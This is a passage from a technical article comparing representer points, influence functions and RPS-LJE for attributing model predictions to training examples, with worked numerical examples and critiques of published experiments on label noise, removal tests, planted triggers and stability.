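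A close match would not validate the individual representer values either. In the one-weight example, two different ways of dividing the same output both added up exactly.

### The experiments of 2018

For their main quantitative experiment, Yeh and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish cars from horses in CIFAR-10 after flipping 40% of the training labels. Its test accuracy was 0.55, barely better than guessing. A simulated user then checked the training images one by one, corrected the wrong labels, and retrained the model. The order of checking was based on the size of each image's coefficient for its own label, based on influence functions, or random. Yeh and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.01 for every model and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

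Checking training examples in order of their coefficients found about as many wrong labels as checking them by influence functions, and both did better than checking at random. Test accuracy after retraining was highest when examples were checked in coefficient order. This supports using the coefficients to clean a dataset, at least when the user can fit the model to the labels. The experiment did not test the representer values, which the ranking did not use.

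Most of the other experiments demonstrated the method on particular images. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, to over 90% accuracy on the Animals with Attributes dataset, and compared representer points with influence functions for its last layer. The two methods chose similar images for a photograph of grizzly bears, but the researchers judged that only representer points returned useful images for a photograph of a rhino.

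In the case of the antelopes mistaken for deer, the network also mistook one of the four inhibitory training photographs for a deer. Yeh and colleagues therefore expected the same confusion across the training set, and found that the network misclassified 8 of the 863 antelope images there, 6 of them as deer. But a network that confuses antelopes with deer on test images would probably do so on training images whatever the cause. A stronger test would have been to correct or remove the four photographs, retrain, and count the errors again, but the paper reports no such experiment.

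Yeh and colleagues also tried the method on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 87.5% accuracy. For one review that the network classified as negative, the top excitatory example was another negative review, and the top inhibitory example was a favourable review with negative language about a character in the film. They described this as preliminary, and a single example cannot show how often the method's output could be interpreted this way.

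### Running time

Speed was the clearest advantage in the 2018 paper. These are its average times in seconds:

| Dataset | Refitting, once | Representer values, per test image | Influence functions, per test image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.09 | 0.10 | 267.08 |
| Animals with Attributes | 12.41 | 0.19 | 172.71 |

At these rates, explaining 1,000 CIFAR-10 images would take under two minutes with representer values and about three days with influence functions.

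The gap in computing time depends heavily on how one computes influence functions. Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) timed them on the language model BERT in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. One test sentence took about five minutes when they included the parameters of the top five layers, but less than 0.01 seconds when they used only the last linear layer. But Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) also used only the last layer in *DualView*, and their influence functions took 785 seconds per CIFAR-10 image. Their refit for representer points took 65 seconds, and each explanation then took 0.003 seconds.

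Much of the reduction in computation therefore comes from ignoring all the other layers, which can also be done with influence functions. Representer points have the further advantage of not needing an inverse Hessian.

### Why the influence scores were zero

Yeh and colleagues found that, for many test images, influence scores were zero or too close to zero to rank the training images usefully, unlike representer values. Among 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, over 300 had an influence score of exactly zero for every training image. For roughly 200 more, the largest score was between 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁸.

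Representer values explained the network's output, while influence functions explained the test loss, which becomes flat when the network is confident and correct. In a two-class network whose correct logit leads by 10, the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is about 0.00005, and with a lead of 20, about 0.000000002. An influence score multiplies this gradient by the gradient for a training example, which is just as small if the network fits that example equally well. Computers round extremely small products to zero, which probably explains the exact zeros.

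A logit does not level off as the network grows more confident. The representer values must also sum to the surrogate's logit, so they cannot all be zero unless the logit is zero. In a two-dimensional toy problem with widely separated classes, Yeh and colleagues again found that every influence score was zero, while representer values picked out training points of both classes near the boundary.

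A score near zero can still be a correct estimate. If the network is almost certain of the right answer, giving slightly more weight to one training image may leave the loss unchanged. In practice, though, rounding error destroys the ranking, and part of the remedy is to explain something other than the loss. Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues (2024), in *quanda*, a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods, describe TRAK, a later method that explains log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the class in question. For two classes this equals the difference between the logits, which keeps growing with confidence. The zeros are therefore a reason not to explain the loss of a confident network, but they are little evidence about whether influence functions or representer points give better attributions in general.

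### The reviewers' objections and the removal test

The three conference reviewers of Yeh and colleagues' paper liked its speed and its use for debugging, but two of them lowered their scores after discussion. They found the comparison of example images subjective. One reviewer asked for heat maps showing which part of an inhibitory image mattered, such as an unlabelled antelope. The published paper includes sensitivity maps for individual training images, but only for a zebra and a moose. Another reviewer asked for the accuracy of the models trained with the penalty. The paper states that weight decay does not reduce accuracy, but it gives no figure for a refitted deep network.

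Another suggestion was to measure the importance of training examples by removing them. For a correctly classified test input, the experimenter would remove the 5% of training examples with the largest absolute representer values, then the top 10% and so on, retraining each time and recording when the prediction becomes wrong. Yeh and colleagues did not publish such a test, but Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a similar one three years later.

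They fine-tuned BERT on SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, and on MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. For each of 50 test inputs, they removed the 50 or 500 training examples that a method ranked highest, retrained, and measured the change in the probability of the class that the model had originally predicted. Some of the average changes, where a larger drop is better, were:

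| Ranking | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representer value | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |
| Inner product only | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function, last layer | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |

On SST-2, removing the top 50 examples by representer value caused the largest drop of all eight methods. On MNLI, removing the top 50 had almost no effect, and removing the top 500 had less effect than with any other method except random choice. The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the larger drop on SST-2 is probably real, but the result for 50 examples on MNLI is hard to distinguish from chance.

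The second row uses the same similarities as the first but omits the coefficients, so comparing the two rows shows the coefficients' effect. The coefficients improved the ranking in one of the four settings and worsened it in the other three, although the difference was small when 500 examples were removed from SST-2. There is therefore little evidence that representer values predict the effect of removal better than a search for similar training examples does.

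### Large values and wrong labels

The reviewer who doubted that a large value is a sign of a wrong label had read a draft with a different experiment, on handwritten 1s and 7s, and a different ranking. The draft ranked training examples by the size of each one's representer value for itself, which is its coefficient multiplied by the squared length of its feature vector. An image with a long feature vector could therefore rank highly even if the model fitted it well. The published version ranks by the coefficient alone, which removes this problem.

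Another reviewer pointed out a puzzling result in the draft. When the simulated user had checked 15% of the data, ranking by loss or by influence had uncovered more wrong labels than random checking but led to lower test accuracy after retraining. Accuracy evidently depends on more than the number of labels corrected. Correcting one label may move the decision boundary more than correcting another, and correcting mostly one class could unbalance the data. It therefore helps that the published experiment reports accuracy as well as the number of wrong labels found.

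Yolcu and colleagues' results seem to contradict the 2018 result. They scored methods on how well they find corrupted labels, using a scale where a random ordering of the training examples gets 0.5 and the best possible ordering gets 1. Representer points scored 0.499 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 0.532 on CIFAR-10. Influence functions scored 0.991 and 0.907.

However, to treat all methods alike, Yolcu and colleagues ranked training images by the sum of their absolute attributions over the whole test set, rather than by the coefficient. For representer points, this favours images that have long feature vectors or resemble many test inputs, and such images are not necessarily mislabelled.

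Their surrogate may also have been fitted to the network's outputs. In a separate test, they checked whether the training image with the highest attribution had the expected class. A layer fitted to labels should do very well on this test if its features are non-negative, because the labels then determine the signs of the representer values. With representer points, the top image had the expected class for only 76% of the MNIST images and 61% of the CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the labels did not determine the signs here. If that is right, the coefficients used to find wrong labels were not computed directly from those labels.

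The two results are therefore compatible. Researchers can find wrong labels using coefficients from a layer fitted to the labels, but may not find them using total attributions from a surrogate. Bareeva and colleagues observe that researchers have developed their tests independently and with different assumptions, so scores from separate papers are often not comparable.

Their toolkit, quanda, addresses this by running several methods through the same tests. It uses Yeh and colleagues' original code for representer points. Its demonstration includes a network fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs, with 30% of the labels wrong. For this test, quanda ranks training examples by self-influence, the attribution an example receives when it is also the test input. For representer points, this is the same ranking as in the 2018 draft, so feature length can again affect the result.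 The toolkit's documentation page, *Explainer Wrappers*, still lists representer points among the supported methods, alongside TRAK and several versions of influence functions.

### Tests with a planted cause

Researchers can avoid some of the subjectivity of judging example images by planting a pattern in the training data and checking whether an attribution method identifies it.

Yolcu and colleagues added a visual mark to some training images of one class and to test images from the other classes. When the network wrongly assigned a marked test image to the chosen class, they checked whether the training image with the highest attribution also had the mark. With representer points, it did for every such test image on MNIST and for 60% on CIFAR-10, where chance would give 3%. These were the best results of any method on both datasets, but the CIFAR-10 figure comes from only 72 images because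 the mark usually didn't make the network choose that class. Yolcu and colleagues were proposing a competing method, so they had no obvious reason to favour representer points.

The method did less well in a backdoor-attack test in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021). K and Søgaard added a trigger pattern to training images of one character and relabelled them as another, so that the network learned to give the second label to any image with the trigger. Using 20 trained networks, they compared the average attributions of poisoned and clean training images for the networks' outputs on poisoned test images. All the methods identified the poisoned training images when the characters were handwritten 0s and 1s. Representer points failed on handwritten As and Bs, where only two versions of TracIn and a cosine similarity between gradients succeeded.

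A method passes Yolcu and colleagues' test if a marked image ranks first, while K and Søgaard require the poisoned images to score higher on average. A method could pass the first test but fail the second if a few poisoned images have very large representer values.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used a flaw already present in the MNLI dataset, where sentence pairs that share many words are more likely to be labeled "entailment", meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. Models learn this shortcut and apply it to pairs where it gives the wrong answer. For such errors, a good attribution method should return training pairs with many shared words. The average overlap was 0.43 for the top pair by representer value and 0.35 for the top ten, compared with 0.40 for randomly chosen training pairs.

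One probable reason for this failure is that training examples with long feature vectors can outrank those that resemble the input more closely. Cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the vectors, selected training pairs with an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary inner product, which representer values use.

### Stability across training runs

Attributions are of little use for cleaning data if they change completely whenever someone retrains the network. K and Søgaard trained small convolutional networks several times with different starting weights and compared each training image's attributions across runs. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. On the handwritten 0s and 1s, the correlation was 0.91 for representer points, 0.04 for leave-one-out retraining and 0.01 for influence functions.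 The results were similar when they changed the order of the training data or the batch size.

Part of this stability may come from the labels alone, if they fix the signs of the representer values in every run. With two classes of equal size, fixed signs would give a rank correlation of 0.75 even if the order within each class were random.

The highest-ranked images provide a better test. If the order within each class were random, the top tenth of the rankings from two runs would overlap by about 20%. K and Søgaard found an overlap of 62%, so the rankings contain stable information beyond the labels. Still, more than a third of the images in the top tenth changed when only the starting weights differed.

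## A share of the score is not the effect of removal

Representer values did poorly in some of the removal tests, but the shares may still have been correct. In a linear model with squared error, shares and removal effects both have exact formulas, so we can compare them without any error from training or approximation.

### From influence functions to representer values

Suppose a model has a single score f(x) = w·φ(x), a loss of ½(y − f(x))² on each training example and a penalty of λ||w||². Write φᵢ for the feature vector of training example i, φₜ for that of the test input, and rᵢ = yᵢ − f(xᵢ) for the residual, the amount by which the output falls short of the target. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score is −rᵢ, so the last-layer theorem gives

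representer value of i = rᵢ φᵢ·φₜ / (2λn).

The gradient of the loss on example i with respect to w is −rᵢφᵢ. If we remove the example but keep the factor 1/n, Koh and Liang's approximation therefore predicts that the score will fall by about

influence estimate for i = rᵢ φₜ·H⁻¹φᵢ / n, where H = (1/n) Σₖ φₖφₖᵀ + 2λI.

As with representer values, a positive number means that the example raises the score.

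The Hessian H is the sum of a term from the training data and a term, 2λI, from the penalty. Without the data term, multiplying by H⁻¹ becomes dividing by 2λ, and the influence estimate becomes the representer value. A representer value is therefore an influence estimate that accounts for how the penalty limits changes in the weights but ignores how the other training examples do.

Representer values also equal the effect of one extra step of gradient descent on a single training example. A step of size η on example i changes the score by η rᵢφᵢ·φₜ, which is the representer value when η = 1/(2λn). The step moves the weights towards fitting example i, and training stops before steps on the other examples can offset the change.

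In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained an L2-regularized logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra step and by the inverse-Hessian estimate, and the two rankings were nearly uncorrelated. Both rankings were based on the loss on the test input, not a logit, so this is indirect evidence about representer values.

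### When the two agree

The influence estimate equals the representer value times 2λ/(c + 2λ) along a direction in which the data's part of the Hessian has curvature c. If 2λ is much larger than c in every direction, this factor is close to 1 and the two quantities nearly agree. If c is the same in every direction, they differ in size but rank the training examples in the same order. Otherwise, representer values overstate the effect of removal most in the directions where c is largest, which are the ones the training data covers best.

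Removing an example with a positive share can even raise the score. Suppose H has 2 in both diagonal entries and 1 in the other two, as can happen when two features tend to be large together. A training example at (1, 0) and a test input at (1, 3) have a similarity of 1, but φₜ·H⁻¹φᵢ is −1/3. If the residual is positive, the example has a positive share of the score, yet removing it would raise the score. This is because the example increases the first weight and so reduces the second, and the test input's score depends mostly on the second.

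For two-class logistic regression, each example's term in the data's part of the Hessian has an extra factor of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. An example's share of the score can therefore be closer to the effect of removing it for a confident classifier than for a squared-error model with the same features and the same λ.

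Yeh and colleagues compared representer values with influence only by experiment. On CIFAR-10, training images of dogs were helpful and those of horses harmful to the same prediction by both measures. But some images had a large representer value and zero influence, and others had a small representer value and a large influence.

### An example with ten points

Take ten training points, all with target 1. Nine have the feature vector (1, 0) and one has (0, 1). Let 2λ = 0.1, so that 2λn = 1.

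The two weights do not interact, so we can solve for them separately. Setting the gradient in the first weight to zero gives 0.9(w₁ − 1) + 0.1w₁ = 0, so w₁ = 0.9. For the second weight, 0.1(w₂ − 1) + 0.1w₂ = 0, so w₂ = 0.5. The residual is 0.1 at each of the nine redundant points and 0.5 at the lone point.

At the test input (6, 1), the score is 6 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 5.9. Each redundant point has a representer value of 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, and the lone point has 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. These values sum to the score, 9 × 0.6 + 0.5 = 5.9, and every redundant point ranks above the lone one.

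If we remove one redundant point and refit the model, the first equation becomes 0.8(w₁ − 1) + 0.1w₁ = 0, so w₁ drops only from 0.9 to 0.889 and the score falls by 0.067. If we instead remove the lone point, only the penalty acts on the second weight, so that weight drops to zero and the score falls by 0.5. The lone point therefore has the larger effect when removed, although it has the smaller share of the score.

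The Hessian here is diagonal, with entries 1 and 0.2, so the influence estimates are 0.1 × 6/(1 × 10) = 0.06 and 0.5 × 1/(0.2 × 10) = 0.25.

| | Each redundant point | Lone point |
|---|---|---|
| Representer value | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Influence estimate | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Exact fall in score after removal | 0.067 | 0.5 |

The influence estimates have the right order but are too small, because they don't account for the curvature that is lost when a point is removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) corrects for this by dividing each estimate by 1 − hᵢ. The leverage hᵢ measures how much of the curvature in an example's own direction comes from that example. For squared error, hᵢ is φᵢ·H⁻¹φᵢ/n and the correction is exact. The leverage is 0.1 for a redundant point and 0.5 for the lone one, so the corrected estimates are 0.06/0.9 = 0.067 and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

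The corrected estimate is approximate for logistic regression, but Rubinstein and Hopkins found that it worked well on five datasets of images, text and sound when they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples and refitted the model. Plain influence functions usually underestimated the effect, and on one dataset they ranked the removed groups in the wrong order. On photographs of dogs and fish, the plain and corrected estimates agreed when λ was large but not when it was small.

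A large λ also brings representer values close to the effects of removal, but only because the model then learns very little. With 2λ = 10 in the ten-point example, a redundant point has a share of 0.055 and a removal effect of 0.051, and for the lone point both are 0.0099. The model outputs 0.08 and 0.01 on training points whose target is 1.

The result also depends on how we define removal. If we average the loss over the nine remaining points and leave λ unchanged, the data gains weight relative to the penalty. Removing a redundant point then raises the score by 0.02, and removing the lone point lowers it by 0.45.

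### Redundant examples and groups

Removing one redundant point has little effect because the other eight still support the same weight. Each further removal has a larger effect. Removing k of the nine lowers the score by 0.6k/(10 − k), which is 0.067 for one point, 0.4 for four and 5.4 for all nine. The ninth removal accounts for 3 of that 5.4.

The ten individual removal effects add up to 1.1, but the score is 5.9. The nine shares add up to 5.4, which equals the effect of removing all nine points together. That match is specific to this example, in which no other point supports the first weight. When the earlier one-weight model is fitted to the targets, its two training examples have shares of −6 and 12. Removing the first raises the score from 6 to 7.2, and removing the second lowers it to 0.

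Most attribution methods score a group by adding up its members' scores, an assumption that *STRIDE* (2026) makes explicit. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* notes that such sums ignore interactions between examples and overcount near-duplicates. Sums can also be too small, as they are here, where the nine exact removal effects add up to 0.6 but removing all nine examples together has an effect of 5.4. Rubinstein and Hopkins's guarantee for groups does not apply, since it requires small groups whose members overlap little. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proposes dividing the sum by the fraction of examples that remain, which gives 0.6/0.1 = 6, or 11% too high.

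Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found the same effect of redundancy in a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They fine-tuned 1,000 copies, each on a random half of a set of questions and answers, and measured how much including a record lowered the loss on that record. The average reduction was 1.410 for unique records and 0.495 for records with four near-duplicates. But the models reproduced the answers with near-duplicates much more closely, with an average text-overlap score of 0.363, compared with 0.070 for unique records. Judging memorization by single removals would therefore have underestimated it for the records that the models were most likely to repeat.

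### Changing a label instead of removing an example

In *Integrated Influence*, Yang, Gu and Sun (2025) argue that removing one example takes away only the information unique to it and leaves whatever it shares with others. They instead keep every example and gradually change the targets from an uninformative baseline to their real values. Each example's effects along the way add up to its contribution, and the contributions sum to the total change in test loss.

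In a squared-error model, the weights are linear in the targets, so changing yᵢ to 0 and refitting lowers the score by exactly yᵢφₜ·H⁻¹φᵢ/n. These effects add up to the score, because a model whose targets are all 0 has w = 0. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) uses this split in a similar example, where all the training points lie on the first axis except one, which lies on the second. The test input is also on the second axis, so the split assigns the whole prediction to that one point and nothing to the redundant points on the first axis.

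In the ten-point example, changing a target to 0 lowers the score by 0.6 for a redundant point and 0.5 for the lone one. These effects equal the points' representer values because all the points on each axis have the same target. In the one-weight model, the effects are 0 and 6, while the representer values are −6 and 12. A method can therefore account for how the other examples limit each change's effect and still produce shares that add up to the score.

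### How researchers now define the target

Researchers increasingly define attribution as a prediction about retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) aims to identify examples without which a newly trained model would no longer show a given behaviour. By this definition, the representer values in the ten-point example give the wrong ranking, even though they are correct shares of the score.

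But "retraining without an example" is still an incomplete definition. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that researchers in its field usually disagree about which counterfactual to study, not about the quality of the estimates. Li and colleagues define an influence by the behaviour measured, the change made to the data or objective, and the training process that follows. They showed that varying any of these can change the ranking even when every effect is computed exactly.

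Measuring the effect of one example on a large network is difficult. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) compared pre-training runs that were identical except for one row of one batch, because any other difference would have obscured the effect. *LoRIF* (2026) instead averaged over 50 random seeds, training a full model and 50 models that each lacked one example for every seed. Testing 50 examples this way took 2,550 runs. For a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) found that removing one example barely changed the output compared with the variation between runs, although the average output shifted slightly.

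Refitting only the last layer avoids this noise because the problem has a single solution. The result is exact for fixed features, but it does not show what would happen if we deleted the example and retrained the whole model. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) gives the same warning about a similar formula for image generators.

This may be why restoring the Hessian does not always help in practice. *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* reports a deletion test on two text datasets, with influence functions computed for the last layer only. Influence functions scored 0.26 and 0.75, and representer points scored 0.37 and 0.86, where higher is better. The influence scores had an uncertainty of about 0.2, so neither method was clearly better at predicting the effect of retraining the network.

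### Choosing between them

The argument for representer values is that they account for the existing model's whole score. A reason to use removal effects instead is that they predict what would happen if a developer removed training examples, and refitting the model without those examples can show that the prediction is wrong.

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) used both shares and removal to study a linear classifier that told male from female gorillas using features from a vision network. Young males that are hard to tell from adult females were four times as common among the images with the largest shares as in the training set. But when the researchers removed every image of any one gorilla and refitted the classifier, its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random male above a random female, changed by at most 0.016. Removing some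 of the gorillas with the largest shares improved the classifier. The classifier therefore did not depend on any one gorilla, including those whose shares showed that they had shaped it.

For debugging, the effect of changing the data matters most, but shares are a good way to find candidates. If someone had mislabelled all nine redundant points, removing them one at a time would make each look harmless, while their shares would reveal the group. The developer could then correct the whole group and refit. Yeh and colleagues' refit on CIFAR-10 took about 7 seconds, so testing 100 groups would take about 12 minutes. The developer should retrain the full network before relying on the correction.

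Which measure an auditor needs depends on the purpose of the audit. Suppose one company supplied four of the nine redundant points and another supplied the other five. Their shares of the score are 2.4 and 3.0, which reasonably describe how much the current model draws on each company's data. But removing the first company's data lowers the score by only 0.4, and removing the second's lowers it by only 0.6. An auditor who wants to know whether the model could do without a supplier needs these smaller numbers, and has to refit the model without all of that supplier's points to get them.

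Shares are usually better for explaining a prediction to a user, because the user wants to know about the score the model gave. It helps to group similar examples and report that nine cases like this one contributed 5.4 of the 5.9, instead of showing nine almost identical photographs. The explanation should not suggest that removing one of them would have lowered the score by 0.6, since the true difference is 0.067.

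## Repeated explanations and the Hessian-corrected version

A user who asks why a network classified an image as a car expects an answer that is specific to that image and doesn't depend on the developer's choice of settings. Sui and colleagues found that the L2 representer can violate both expectations. They applied it to a small ResNet that told horses from cars in CIFAR-10. Changing λ changed the top training images, but switching to another test image with the same predicted class did not.

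Their alternative, RPS-LJE (representer point selection via local Jacobian expansion), keeps the given network's last layer unchanged and uses the Hessian instead of a penalty. The "Jacobian" in the name is the gradient of the loss.

### The effect of λ

For one test image, Sui and colleagues refitted the last layer with four values of λ. These were the identification numbers of the top three training images:

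| λ | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 4622 | 1612 | 4947 |
| 0.0001 | 1499 | 3291 | 3749 |
| 0.01 | 4275 | 3291 | 1499 |
| 0.1 | 4275 | 3749 | 3112 |

None of the three images at the smallest λ appears in any other row.

Sui and colleagues blame the gap between the given network and the surrogate, since the representer values explain only the surrogate. But they also report that the sum of the representer values correlated at 0.999 with the true prediction for every λ they tried between 0.00001 and 0.1, so by that measure all the surrogates matched the network equally well.

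Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't change a correlation, but it can by itself change how the training images rank. Suppose the logit for "car" leads the logit for "horse" by 2 on training image A and by 6 on training image B, so the given network's probabilities for "car" are 0.881 and 0.998. A weak penalty that multiplies both leads by 0.9 lowers the probabilities by 0.023 and 0.002. The coefficients are proportional to these differences, so A's is eleven times as large as B's. A strong penalty that multiplies both leads by 0.1 lowers the probabilities by 0.331 and 0.352, so B has the larger coefficient.

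If the targets were the labels, the coefficient would be proportional to 1 − p, and A would come first in both cases. Some of the dependence on λ may therefore come from refitting the layer to the network's own outputs. Whatever the cause, a good match between the surrogate and the network does not show which λ to choose.

### One list for a whole class

With λ fixed, four test images of cars had the same top three training images in the same order. When Sui and colleagues varied λ from 0.001 to 10, the top training image changed several times, but at each λ it was the same for all four test images.

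They saw the same thing in an LSTM trained on IMDB film reviews. Among their examples, four positive test reviews had the same three top-ranked training reviews, and two negative ones shared a different three.

This pattern can arise when coefficients vary much more than similarities. Suppose two training images of cars have coefficients of 0.01 and 0.001, and similarities between images of cars vary by 5%, from 200 to 210. For one test image, the representer values might be 0.01 × 200 = 2 and 0.001 × 210 = 0.21. For another test image, with the similarities swapped, they would be 2.1 and 0.2. The first training image ranks higher in both cases. Two training images can change order between test images only if their coefficients are within about 5% of each other, which is unlikely at the top of the list when coefficients vary by a factor of ten or more.

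Similarities within a class vary little when the class's feature vectors lie close together. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that when training continues after an image classifier fits every label, the last-layer feature vectors of each class converge on their average, an effect they called neural collapse. Sui and colleagues did not measure how tightly their features clustered, but their network classified every test image correctly, so clustering is a plausible cause.

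The coefficients can still differ widely because the softmax is exponential. For a confident two-class network, 1 − p is approximately e^(−lead). If the layer is fitted to the labels, a training image with a lead of 7.7 has about ten times the coefficient of one with a lead of 10.

If the last layer receives nearly the same vector for every car, it computes every car's score in nearly the same way, so the repeated lists are correct. But they describe the class as a whole, so they don't help explain why the network got one particular car wrong.

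Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same tendency in other methods that rank training examples by gradients. Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients, so the same few examples can seem influential for every test input. RelatIF corrects for this by dividing an example's influence by the size of the parameter change it would cause. Hammoudeh and Lowd rescale every gradient to length 1, which removes the effect of the loss but keeps the direction, while RPS-LJE uses the Hessian.

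### Deriving RPS-LJE

Write W† for the last-layer weights of the given network, Lᵢ(W) for the loss on training example i with the features held fixed, and L(W) for the average of these losses, without a penalty. The derivation has six steps:

1. Assume that training has nearly converged, so ∇L(W†) ≈ 0.
2. Take one step of gradient ascent from W† to nearby weights W*, where the loss is slightly higher.
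3. Approximate the gradient at W† from its value at W*: ∇L(W†) ≈ ∇L(W*) + H(W† − W*), where H is the Hessian at W*.
4. Set the left side to zero and solve: W† ≈ W* − H⁻¹∇L(W*).
5. Write the average gradient as a sum over examples: W† ≈ Σᵢ (1/n)[W* − H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(W*)].
6. Multiply by φ(x) to get the logits: z ≈ Σᵢ (1/n)[W*φ(x) − (H⁻¹∇Lᵢ(W*))φ(x)].

The fourth step is one step of Newton's method, which looks for a minimum by treating the loss as quadratic.

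The method moves uphill and then calculates the way back from W*, which Sui and colleagues describe in their conference slides as an anchor point for the expansion. At an exact minimum the full gradient is zero, so ascent using it would not move the parameters. They instead use stochastic gradient ascent, which estimates the gradient from a batch of examples and so usually moves them a little.

The one-weight model from earlier sections shows what each example receives. Its two training examples have features 1 and 2 and targets 0 and 6, and training without a penalty gives W† = 2.4. Let the anchor be W* = 2.5. The two gradients there are 2.5 and −2, which average 0.25, and the Hessian is 2.5. The Newton step gives 2.5 − 0.25/2.5 = 2.4, as it should. For a new input with feature 3, the score of 7.2 splits as follows:

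| | First example | Second example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal part, W*φ(x)/n | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.5 |
| Individual part | −1.5 | 1.2 | −0.3 |
| Total | 2.25 | 4.95 | 7.2 |

The equal part is the same for every training example. As W* approaches W†, the individual parts approach −1.44 and 1.44, which cancel, so the equal parts account for the entire score. The individual parts cancel in any network at a stationary point, because the individual gradients there sum to zero.

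The values add up to the given network's logit, which the L2 representer does not guarantee, but they do so because the method gives each of the n training examples 1/n of the logit, whatever the example contains. The CIFAR-10 experiment had about 10,000 training images, so each would receive about one ten-thousandth of the logit before differences between images are taken into account.

### Problems with the published coefficient

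Sui and colleagues did not stop at the sixth step. To get the familiar form of a coefficient times φ(xᵢ)·φ(x), they wrote the coefficient as

αᵢ = W*/(n φ(xᵢ)) − (1/n) H⁻¹ ∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ.

The first term divides by a vector, and Sui and colleagues explain that they take the reciprocal of each entry. The formula reproduces the totals in the table when there is a single feature, but it generally fails with two. If W* = (1, 1), φ(xᵢ) = (2, 1) and φ(x) = (1, 3), the product W*φ(x) is 4. The reciprocals of φ(xᵢ) are 0.5 and 1, so W* times the reciprocal vector is 1.5, and multiplying by the similarity of 5 gives 7.5. Multiplying feature by feature before adding would restore the 4, but the similarity would no longer be an inner product. Neither version works when a feature of xᵢ is zero, as features after a ReLU often are.

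The second term has a different problem. The gradient ∇Lᵢ contains φ(xᵢ), and the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ multiplies the whole gradient, so one generally cannot move φ(xᵢ) outside the product H⁻¹∇Lᵢ. For a model with a single score, the correct similarity is φ(x)·H⁻¹φ(xᵢ). In an example from the previous section, this was −1/3 while the ordinary inner product was 1, so the ordinary inner product can even have the wrong sign.

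The sum in the sixth step avoids both problems. Under this reading, RPS-LJE gives each training example a constant plus its influence on the logit, calculated for the last layer at W* instead of W†. The constant doesn't change the order, so for a given input RPS-LJE ranks the training examples as last-layer influence functions would.

The results for the two neural networks fit this reading. For each of three CIFAR-10 test images, Sui and colleagues show the four training images with the most positive values and the four with the most negative. RPS-LJE and last-layer influence functions agree on 22 of the 24. For each test input, the researchers also computed the rank correlation between the two methods' values for the training examples in either method's top five. The median was 1 for both the ResNet and the LSTM.

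For XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees, the median rank correlation was −0.14. Sui and colleagues attribute such differences to the form of the two expressions, because influence functions multiply by a factor that depends only on the test input, while RPS-LJE adds a term that depends only on the test input. However, multiplying every training example's score by the same factor can only preserve or reverse their order, and adding the same term to every score leaves the order unchanged. The explanation would work if the added term varied between training examples, as it does when dividing by φ(xᵢ) entry by entry. Other possible causes are a nearly singular Hessian or an anchor too far from W†.

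### How the Hessian reduces repetition

Every training example has the same Hessian, so it does not single out the badly fitted ones. On the corrected reading, the Hessian mainly changes the similarities. Sui and colleagues argue instead that the inverse Hessian keeps training examples with large errors from dominating the ranking, and Hammoudeh and Lowd likewise write that the new coefficient depends less on the loss.

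Suppose half of a class has the feature vector (10, 0.5) and half has (10, −0.5), and a test input has (10, 0.5). The test input's ordinary inner products with the two halves are 100.25 and 99.75, which differ by 0.5%. For squared error, H is diagonal with entries 100 and 0.25, so the corrected similarities are 100/100 + 0.25/0.25 = 2 for the first half and 100/100 − 0.25/0.25 = 0 for the second. Dividing by the curvature shrinks the direction all the examples share and magnifies the one in which they differ, so the similarity can now outweigh a large difference in coefficients.

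For the four cars with identical L2 lists, the RPS-LJE lists barely overlapped. Their four top-three lists contained 11 different training images out of a possible 12.

Sui and colleagues also replaced one word in each of three training reviews with a synonym, for example "good" with "great", and checked which training example each method ranked first for the altered review. RPS-LJE and influence functions ranked the original review first every time, while the L2 representer never did. This test has a clear right answer, unlike judging whether two reviews seem related, but it only shows whether a method can find a near-copy.

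### The remaining assumptions

RPS-LJE works without a refit but requires the model to be near a stationary point. The derivation begins by setting the gradient at W† to zero, contrary to Hammoudeh and Lowd's statement that the method does not presume a stationary point. Sui and colleagues state the assumption and name early stopping, which ends training before the loss has settled, as an exception.

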